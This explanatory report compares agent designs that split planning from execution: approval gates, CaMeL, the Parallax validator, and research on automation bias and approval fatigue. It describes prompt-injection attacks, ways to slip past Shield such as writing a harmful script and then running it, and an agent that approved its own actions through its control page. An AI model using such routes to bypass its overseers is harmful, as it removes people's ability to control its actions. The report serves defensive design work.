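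The action guard relies on labels that developers give each type of action. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the user has to approve it. Scrolling a page is "never irreversible", so it proceeds immediately. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", because a click can open a menu or place an order. In that case, a separate language model decides whether to ask the user.

Ordinary software therefore enforces plan approval and the two clear categories, while the third depends on a model's judgement. Agents that use a screen will find the third category hard to avoid. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a click means little in itself but can confirm a destructive operation.

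Magentic-UI also runs its agents in isolated containers with a fresh browser that has none of the user's saved logins. The agents need permission to visit any website that isn't on a list the user has set. If the guard misses a dangerous click, the agent may still lack the access to do damage.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 24 scenarios involving a malicious request, website or pop-up, and none of the attacks succeeded under the default settings. The test was small, and the developers wrote the scenarios. All the protections were on at once, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

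They then disabled the protections in an experimental version that ran on GPT-4o, an older model. Without them, text on a web page could make the agent misbehave, and in one case the agent logged into its own control page to approve its actions. The agent must not have access to the page with the approval button, because approval offers no protection if the agent can give it to itself.

### Confirmations in Operator and Bedrock

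OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent launched in January 2025, relied more on the model to stop at the right time. Its safeguards varied with the sensitivity of the task. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent asked the user to take over the browser and enter passwords or payment details, and did not record what they typed. It was supposed to ask for confirmation before a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions and decisions on job applications. On sensitive sites such as email, a watch mode required the user to supervise the work and paused it if they left.

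Watch mode is a software control, but confirmations and refusals depend on the model's training. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, it fine-tuned the model on examples of when to confirm and when to refuse. In OpenAI's tests, the new version asked for confirmation in 94% of cases, up from 92%, and before every financial transaction. If a task contained ten actions like those tested, and the model's lapses were independent, the model would skip at least one confirmation about 46% of the time. A separate monitor examined the screen and paused the agent if it detected anything suspicious, which gave some protection when the model failed to ask.

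OpenAI combined Operator's browser with its research agent in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the resulting product as building on Operator's controls and adding others, partly because the product could also run code and read connected accounts.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents, lets developers separate planning from execution in software. A developer can require user confirmation for an action. When the agent selects that action, the service sends its name and parameters to the developer's application, which asks the user to confirm or deny it. With return of control, the service also sends the action and its parameters to the application, but the application carries out the action itself and reports the result to the agent.

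In the storage example, user confirmation would leave the agent connected to the deletion function but require the user to answer yes or no before it ran. With return of control, the company could keep the deletion token in its own application. The agent could then only name a snapshot, and the application could check for other backups before acting. Neither mode helps with an action the developer forgot to mark, and an application that receives a returned action can run it without asking anyone. Bedrock also lets administrators restrict credentials through Amazon's permission system, a type of control Wang and colleagues rank among the hardest to bypass.

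### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

Approval steps pause an agent so that someone can judge its plan. Other designs fix the plan early so that nothing the agent reads later can add to it. These designs are meant to counter prompt injection, in which text inside a document, web page or email affects the model as an instruction would. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

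In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model reads only the user's request and writes a fixed list of tool calls, which software then runs. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that emails the boss, with the address already filled in and the body left blank. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't add a third call or change the recipient. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, summarises the method as planning in a trusted state and then keeping the plan unchanged, but adds that it needs other controls too.

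One such control restricts what a model may return after reading untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be misclassified as an invoice and included, but its contents can't make the agent send other files.

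CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this approach by making the plan a computer program:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program that calls tools.
2. Ordinary software runs the program in the order written.
3. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it calls a second model that has no tools.
4. The program passes the second model's answer on as a variable, so the planning model never reads it.
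5. Before each tool call, the system checks a set of permissions, and it refuses by default where nobody has assigned any.

For the calendar request, the program would read the calendar, have the second model format the entries, and email the result. Ordinary software enforces the order of the steps, so the protection doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack.

The defence doesn't cover text that the user pastes into the request, because the planner treats the whole request as trusted. It also doesn't catch the planner's own mistakes, so if the fixed plan names the wrong snapshot to delete, the system will delete that snapshot.

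### The storage bill under two designs

The storage task shows what each approach requires of the engineer. Suppose first that the company uses a system like Magentic-UI. If the Orchestrator writes its plan before examining the account, it can make step six no more specific than "find snapshots from finished projects and delete them". The engineer could add "keep anything from the customer database" before accepting the plan. Otherwise, the agent finds the snapshot with the obsolete name and prepares to delete it.

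If the developers have labelled deletion as always irreversible, the action guard now shows the engineer the specific snapshot and prompts for a yes or no, which gives the engineer a second chance to look it up. But if the agent is working through the cloud provider's website, it deletes the snapshot by clicking, and a model determines whether the engineer gets a prompt first.

A system like CaMeL would instead need a program written before the agent has seen any snapshot names. The deletion step might be:

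```
for s in list_snapshots():
    if s.age_days > 365 and s.project in finished_projects:
        delete_snapshot(s.id)
```

The engineer supplies the list of finished projects. Text in a snapshot's description can't add a command to this program. But the program deletes the only backup just as the original agent would have, because the snapshot is old and belongs to a finished project. The reviewer has to notice a missing condition, such as:

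```
and other_backups(s.disk) > 0
```

If somebody adds that condition, software checks it for every snapshot and keeps the backup even if the engineer doesn't know about it. This works only if the cloud provider's records show which backups exist. The engineer also has to be able to read code, which is why Mozannar and colleagues chose sentences over programs for Magentic-UI's plans. They accepted less flexible plans that could not include branches or parallel steps.

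### Separating the reasoning process from the executing one

Even in ordinary agents, the model only requests actions, and the harness runs them. But the harness usually has broad access to the user's machine and may do little to check the requests. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) proposes dividing the software into two operating-system processes with different powers. The agent process holds the conversation with the model and can reach only the model provider and the engine process. It cannot access files or run commands. The engine process holds the tools and credentials but makes no plans. At startup, the agent process tries several actions that should be blocked, such as writing a file, and the system does not run if any succeeds.

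A validator called Shield sits between the two. It treats every request as if the agent were already under an attacker's control, and can apply four tiers of checks:

- **Fixed rules** allow or deny an action by its type and target.
- **Two automatic classifiers** look for dangerous patterns, and either can block an action.
- **A separate language model** judges the less certain cases. It sees the proposed action but not the conversation, so the agent can't argue its case.
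- **A person** decides what remains. If nobody answers within five minutes, the default is to deny.

An error at any tier blocks the action. Parallax also labels sensitive data so that Shield can stop it from leaving the machine. Before changing or deleting a file, Parallax saves a copy.

Fokou tested Shield by sending it harmful tool calls directly, without a model. In earlier runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B had refused all the harmful requests themselves, so those runs could not show what Shield added. The direct test had 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions.

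| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

Fokou's first set of rules missed some credential files and system folders. He added rules and 17 detection patterns to close the gaps that testing had exposed, and the table reports results after those changes. Developers normally improve rules this way, but it means the figures partly measure how well Shield handles attacks its author had already seen. New attacks could succeed more often. The sample of legitimate actions is also small. Even if Shield wrongly blocked 5% of such actions, it would have about an 8% chance of blocking none in a random sample of 50.

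The test provides even less evidence about human approval, because a program answered in place of a person and only 4 of the 12 cases designed to reach that step did so.

The three attacks that succeeded show a weakness of judging actions without context. The language model approved deleting a temporary file, sending data to a plausible web address, and running a command that lists a program's settings. Each action could be innocent, and the conversation might have shown whether it was, but Fokou had withheld the conversation to protect the model from manipulation. Shield also checks the command that runs a script but not the script's contents, so an agent could write harmful code to a file and then ask to run it.

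Process separation therefore ensures that every request reaches the validator, but the validator can still make the wrong decision. In the storage example, Shield would receive a well-formed request to delete a snapshot, with no information that the snapshot was the only backup. Parallax could not restore it either, because its saved copies cover the user's machine and not a cloud provider's systems. Fokou recommends a fixed rule that sends irreversible actions on outside systems to a person, so the result again depends on that person's attention.

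### Plan-level and action-level approval compared

Wang and colleagues found some form of approval during execution in 15 of the 21 products. They classify approval designs by what the user approves, what triggers the request, how the user can respond and what information the user sees. Plan-level and action-level approval differ in all four respects.

| | Plan-level approval | Action-level approval |
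|---|---|---|
| Granularity | One decision on a plan or checkpoint | One decision per command, tool call or file change |
| Trigger | A plan is ready | Every action, or only those that leave a sandbox, match a dangerous pattern or seem risky |
| Options | Often approval with comments or edits | Usually allow or deny, often with "always allow" |
| Information shown | A summary of the steps | Usually the raw command, sometimes with an explanation of the risk or the exact file changes |

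Most products that ask the user for approval do so command by command and give little help with the decision. They often show a single line of code, and some ask only whether to allow the action. A plan shows more of the purpose but fewer specifics. In ACE, a research design, the user approves an abstract plan, and the system then chooses the specific tool calls. For the storage task, the user could approve "delete unused snapshots" without seeing which ones.

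The rule for when an agent asks for approval determines how many requests the user receives. Codex automatically approves most actions inside its sandbox and asks only when an action would cross the boundary. Anthropic reported that a similar approach reduced approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. This approach helps only if the sandbox contains nothing valuable, so it would not have protected the database in the Replit case.

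The options also affect later requests. If the engineer chooses "always allow" for a harmless snapshot deletion, the agent may not ask about the backup. Wang and colleagues observe that such permissions tend to accumulate during a session, and they name only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, that support narrowing them.

The survey also found that none of the 21 products used labels on data to restrict what an agent may do, which is the category it puts CaMeL in. Wang and colleagues take the popularity of human approval as evidence that it is more reliable than automated alternatives. This is weak evidence, because an approval button is easy to add and lets a company leave the decision to the user, whether or not the user reads the request. Codex's auto-review mode is one exception to the general reliance on people, since a second agent can approve actions.

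### What the separation costs

Some tasks are hard to plan because the agent has to act to learn what the plan should be. Thareja and colleagues describe an agent rebuilding a computation that produces images of a black hole. The first two runs failed because some software packages were missing. The agent diagnosed the failure from the logs, repaired the packages with the user's approval and completed a third run without errors, all in under an hour. A plan that nobody could change after the first run would have failed, and a planner with read-only access might not have found the problem.

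The usual remedy is to let the agent replan, which means a person must review the plan again. Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9% of tasks in WebGames, a set of browser puzzles. Those tests ran without a person, but in normal use someone would have had to approve each new plan. The rate was high partly because a solved puzzle displays a password, so the agent could tell when it hadn't succeeded. On tasks without such a signal, an agent may replan less often only because it doesn't notice that its plan has failed.

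Designs that fix the plan early lose more flexibility. They can handle the storage cleanup if the program includes the right conditions, but not a request to examine the account and do whatever seems sensible, because the planner would have to anticipate everything the account might contain. CaMeL can't carry out a request to read a file and follow its instructions, because the planning model writes the program without seeing those instructions. According to Wang and colleagues, CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation. The defence isn't necessarily responsible for the whole shortfall, because an unprotected agent would also have failed some tasks. They report a smaller loss for RTBAS, a research system that asks the user only about risky actions. It prevented all the targeted attacks in its tests and completed 2% less of the work.

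Automatic checks also take time. In Parallax, the fixed rules took less than a millisecond, but the classifiers and the language model each took about two seconds for a typical request. If all forty requests in the storage cleanup needed one of those slower checks, the checks would add roughly 80 seconds. Fokou expects to make the classifiers much faster. Human approval takes longer and varies more. When Mozannar and colleagues interviewed people who had tried Magentic-UI, their main complaint was delay.

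Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, a language model generated safety rules but missed nearly 30% of those needed. Rules can also be too strict. Parallax's maximum setting would block about one in three of a developer's legitimate actions, and the developer might well turn the protection off.

Waiting for approval can also make a plan less safe, because conditions change in the meantime. Chen and colleagues note that what an agent knows about a computer may be out of date by the time it acts. The storage agent might correctly list a disk as unused in the morning, and another team might attach it to a machine before the engineer approves the plan in the afternoon. The executor should therefore check that the facts behind the approval still hold immediately before it deletes anything.

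## When people treat a machine's recommendation as a decision

Research on pilots, plant operators and doctors gives some idea of how many bad plans a human reviewer will catch, because they also had the final say over a machine's recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

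Suppose the storage agent marks two of its eight steps as risky, but not step six. An engineer who looks only at the marked steps makes an error of omission. If the agent describes the snapshot as obsolete and the engineer approves its deletion without opening the cloud provider's list of backups, that is an error of commission.

### The flight simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The volunteers were 80 students, half of them with the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for an experiment with the same design.

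Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The computer aid stayed silent on six of these 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

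Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The aid nevertheless improved the overall score, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. Its users did much better on the 88 events it handled correctly. On the 12 where it failed, they got about 5.6 right, judging from the totals, compared with 11.8 for the students working alone.

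By these figures, the aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and lost about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. It failed on 12% of events in the experiment. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates and all mistakes were equally serious, the aid would be worth having as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events. If a mistake on one of its failures were ten times as serious as an ordinary mistake, that limit would drop to about 2.4%.

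The students followed the aid even though they did not think it was infallible. On average, they believed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka's group then tested several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about errors of omission and commission reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events.

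The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have caught more. Skitka reports that a companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. The results suggest that reminding people to check carefully before they approve an agent's actions will achieve little by itself.

### Looking without noticing

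Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained both kinds of error mainly by where people direct their attention. They linked automation bias to complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated process. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The students in the flight simulator were in this position, and so is an engineer who receives an approval request during other work.

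This account suggests making reviewers look at the evidence before they approve. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that this may not be enough. In the study, 56 engineering students were trained to manage a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, they had to identify the fault, order a repair and keep the system stable in the meantime. Three groups of 14 had an automated aid, and a fourth worked without one. The aid's diagnoses were correct until late in the experiment, when it gave a wrong one.

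Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong, but had spent less time on each than the students who caught the error. Those who caught it slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while the others continued at their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways of making the same mistake: a person may not look at the evidence, may look and decide to believe the machine anyway, or may look without taking in what the evidence shows. A company can detect the first by recording which pages its reviewers open. It could not tell from that record whether an engineer studied the snapshot's details or just opened the page and approved the deletion out of habit.

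Seeing an automated aid fail seems to make people more careful. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, students who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without adequate checks. In their own second experiment, a failure affected people more strongly than a period of reliable service. A reviewer who has seen only good plans from an agent may therefore not check the first bad one adequately.

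### Skills that approval does not exercise

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation can erode the abilities people need to supervise it. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch for faults and take over when necessary. Operators had learned to do both by running the plant themselves. Once they stopped, their manual skills deteriorated and their knowledge became harder to recall.

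The first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on what they learned before automation, but their successors can't. An engineer who spent years clearing storage accounts by hand might remember that one team kept its backups under the name of a finished project. Someone who has only approved an agent's plans has had less chance to learn this.

Bainbridge thought advice caused a similar problem. People who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice thinking the problem through. Withholding execution authority from the agent therefore may not preserve the engineer's skill. If the engineer pastes in the commands the agent recommends, the agent is still doing the diagnosis and planning.

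She also doubted that people could stay alert enough to monitor a reliable machine. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

The hardest problem in Bainbridge's account is that a company often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task", since the operator can't repeat the computer's reasoning in the time available and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

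Reviewing a storage plan is usually easier than this. The engineer can take an hour over it, and can check whether another backup exists without reproducing the agent's reasoning, but has to know to look for one. Bainbridge recommended having operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise regularly on a simulator. A company could similarly have its engineers do some storage cleanups themselves. Bainbridge also noted that the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they give operators the fewest chances to practise.

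### Whether the danger begins with recommending

If people often accept bad recommendations, an AI without execution authority could still do much of the harm that an agent could. A well-known result from a 2014 meta-analysis seems to support this. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing more and less automated versions of a task. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it functioned, but made performance worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom helped write the meta-analysis, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

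The meta-analysis used rank correlations, where −1 means that performance always fell as automation increased. For performance after a breakdown, the correlation was −0.34 across all the experiments with relevant data. In experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected or carried out actions, it was −0.90. This could mean that the main danger arises when a machine starts recommending what to do.

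The evidence for that reading is thin, because only two experiments supplied the figure of −0.90. One was the life-support experiment. Its three aids differed in how much they did:

- The first diagnosed the fault.
- The second diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do.
- The third did both and, once the student confirmed, carried out the actions.

At the end, all the students had to manage without an aid. Those who had used the first or second aid had become better at stabilising the system by hand, but those who had used the third had not. Recommendations alone therefore did not cause the loss of skill, which appeared when the machine took over the actions. The other experiment compared an aid that diagnosed faults with one that also acted, so it can't isolate the effect of recommendations.

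The correlation also measures how well people take over after an aid stops working, whereas a reviewer has to notice when a working aid has given bad advice. The life-support experiment tested this too, with 14 students in each group. A wrong diagnosis misled 6 students whose aid only diagnosed, 7 whose aid also recommended actions, and 5 whose aid would act once they confirmed. In the group without an aid, 1 student got the same fault wrong. The differences among the three aids were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a substantial difference.

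In that experiment, a wrong diagnosis was enough to cause the problem, even before the machine recommended an action. Similarly, the agent's mistake in the storage example is its belief that the snapshot is useless. Other experiments suggest that recommendations make the problem worse. In one that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Inaccurate information harmed their decisions more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified the kind of icing.

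Letting the machine act may also make people less likely to notice its errors. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) describes an experiment in which people tracked other vessels from a simulated submarine. Some received recommendations on how to classify each vessel, while for others the automation made the classifications itself. Late in the task, the automation started getting classifications wrong, and people were less likely to notice when it classified the vessels itself than when it made recommendations.

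The life-support experiment offers weak evidence of the same pattern. Students whose aid would act for them spent less time checking its diagnoses than students whose aid only diagnosed. For the most complicated faults, they also skipped more of the laborious checks than either of the other groups. However, they were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis.

These experiments support a weaker claim than the meta-analysis seemed to. A machine can mislead people even if it has no power to act, so withholding execution authority does not remove that danger. Granting that authority can still make matters worse, because people may check less and lose practice at doing the work.

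Researchers also disagree about how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and found no support for the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues reply that the fault in that experiment was in the plant's pressure relief system, while the automation helping the operators kept working. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex real workplaces is still an open question.

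The basic pattern has recurred in simpler tasks. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports an air traffic control task in which people had to detect aircraft on conflicting courses. Compared with people working unaided, those with an automated aid were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

### Rare errors

Most plans from a good agent are harmless, which makes the harmful ones harder to catch. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this low-prevalence effect by asking people to look for tools among other objects, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

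A reviewer's catch rate may therefore fall as the agent improves. If the same rates applied to plans, a reviewer checking a thousand plans would miss 16 of the 100 harmful ones when 10% were harmful, and 3 of the 10 when 1% were. The company would still be safer, but a tenfold improvement in the agent would have reduced the harm only about fivefold.

Reading a plan differs from searching an image, so these figures may not carry over. Even so, a company that tests its reviewers on a set of plans in which half are harmful will probably overestimate how many harmful plans they will catch in ordinary work.

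### Physicians with advice from a language model

Language models advise on far more subjects than a cockpit alarm does, and they explain their advice in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how physicians respond when such advice is wrong. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

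Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see either error-free recommendations or recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

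Both groups had access to the model, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. Part of the gap may exist because the second group didn't get correct advice on three cases, and the trial can't show that those physicians would have done better alone. It does show that 20 hours of training wasn't enough for them to fully compensate for the model's errors. Half of the advice that group received was also wrong, a much higher rate than a physician would expect from a useful product. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, physicians would catch a smaller share of errors in practice.

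### When people override the machine

People do sometimes reject a machine's mistakes, including in work with serious consequences. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer model helps by showing them a risk score for each report.

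A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores, and the staff did not know about it. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people simply do what a machine recommends, because it comes from experienced staff making real decisions. It does not show that they caught every error. The staff had also heard what the caller said and could consult records about the family, so a wrong score could conflict with something they already knew.

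The students in the flight simulator also had accurate information, on their gauges, and still followed most of the wrong instructions. But they had to notice the contradiction while tracking a target with a joystick, in a task they had just learned, whereas the hotline staff examined each report as the main part of their job. An engineer reviewing a storage plan could resemble either group, depending on whether they know the account and have time to look at it.

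### How European law treats recommendations

The difference between advising and deciding can also determine people's legal rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. When a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision and that the agency had only supplied information.

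The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender could not explain how the agency had reached the score.

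The court looked at what determined the outcome, much as Aghion and Tirole distinguish real authority from the formal right to decide. A company can't be sure of avoiding the restriction just by having an employee approve each result. But the ruling concerns decisions about people, so it would not cover a storage cleanup.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

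The training results in Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness will only partly help. For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, Article 14 goes further and generally requires two people to verify each match separately. Skitka's pairs worked side by side on one screen, so the results don't show whether two independent checks would work better.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

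## What people do when asked to approve single actions

With action-level approval, the engineer in the storage bill example answers about forty requests, one of which is to delete the only backup. Research on pilots and students suggests that the engineer could easily miss it. But those people were responding to alarms and diagnoses, not to a coding agent that may ask for permission dozens of times a day. By late 2026 there was direct evidence of how people answer such requests. Much of it concerns approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up.

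### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

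The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. In this setting, a second model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
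|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers for each command would have stopped 943 of them (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

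People's catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. In the earlier example where one plan in ten is harmful and costs the company 100, the agent is worth using only if the catch rate is at least 12.7%. Testers met that threshold early on but not after 50 prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

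Anthropic published the results when it made auto mode the default for most of its plans, so it had a commercial reason to welcome them. The test also differed from ordinary work in ways that could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers had no code of their own to lose, whereas a developer may know which folder holds something irreplaceable. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, and the planted commands were easier to recognise as dangerous than, for example, a request to delete a snapshot with an obsolete name. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve obviously dangerous commands, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how an engineer would do on a familiar account.

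The result also doesn't show why the testers approved the command. Besides those who didn't read it or take it in, some may have understood it and assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter.

Willison (2026), a programmer and outside commentator, accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests do not make people safe, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

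Anthropic had been more cautious in March 2026. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. The company wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people review that carefully, at least when the code isn't theirs.

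### A smaller experiment with plainer prompts

An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

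The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested ones. They did worst on a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many people would find harmless. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%. They also refused about 6% of the necessary actions.

Several differences could explain why these people did better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the requests they saw should have been refused, and people find rare targets harder to spot than common ones. The prompts described each action in ordinary language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 requests, and their only task was to supervise the assistant. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most, and neither put anyone's real money or data at risk.

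Yan's other two groups were asked to approve fewer actions but did not block more of the unrequested ones. For 44 people, a model had already approved the actions it classified as safe, leaving 10 for them to decide, including all seven unrequested ones. The participants approved 46% of those seven.

The remaining 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the participants approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions overall, counting those their "never" rules stopped.

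Fewer prompts therefore don't guarantee more careful answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. All three groups reported similarly high control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of how much harm the approval step prevents.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

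In ordinary use, people approve almost every action they are asked to approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company thinks such a high rate is a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate on its own is weak evidence of careless review, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Most stayed inside the sandbox, but 720 would have required a user's approval. The automatic reviewer rejected 7 of those. If its judgements were right, a perfect human reviewer would have approved 99% of the 720 requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve.

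Claude Code's users reject 3% of approval prompts, and many of the commands they reject may be harmless ones they didn't want for other reasons. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit, though a plan gives them more to disagree with.

Many users set the tool to skip prompts, which is the stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command. Another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost anything, so these rules permit nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

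OpenAI found that some of its own staff also gave broad approvals in advance. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizeable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had given Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

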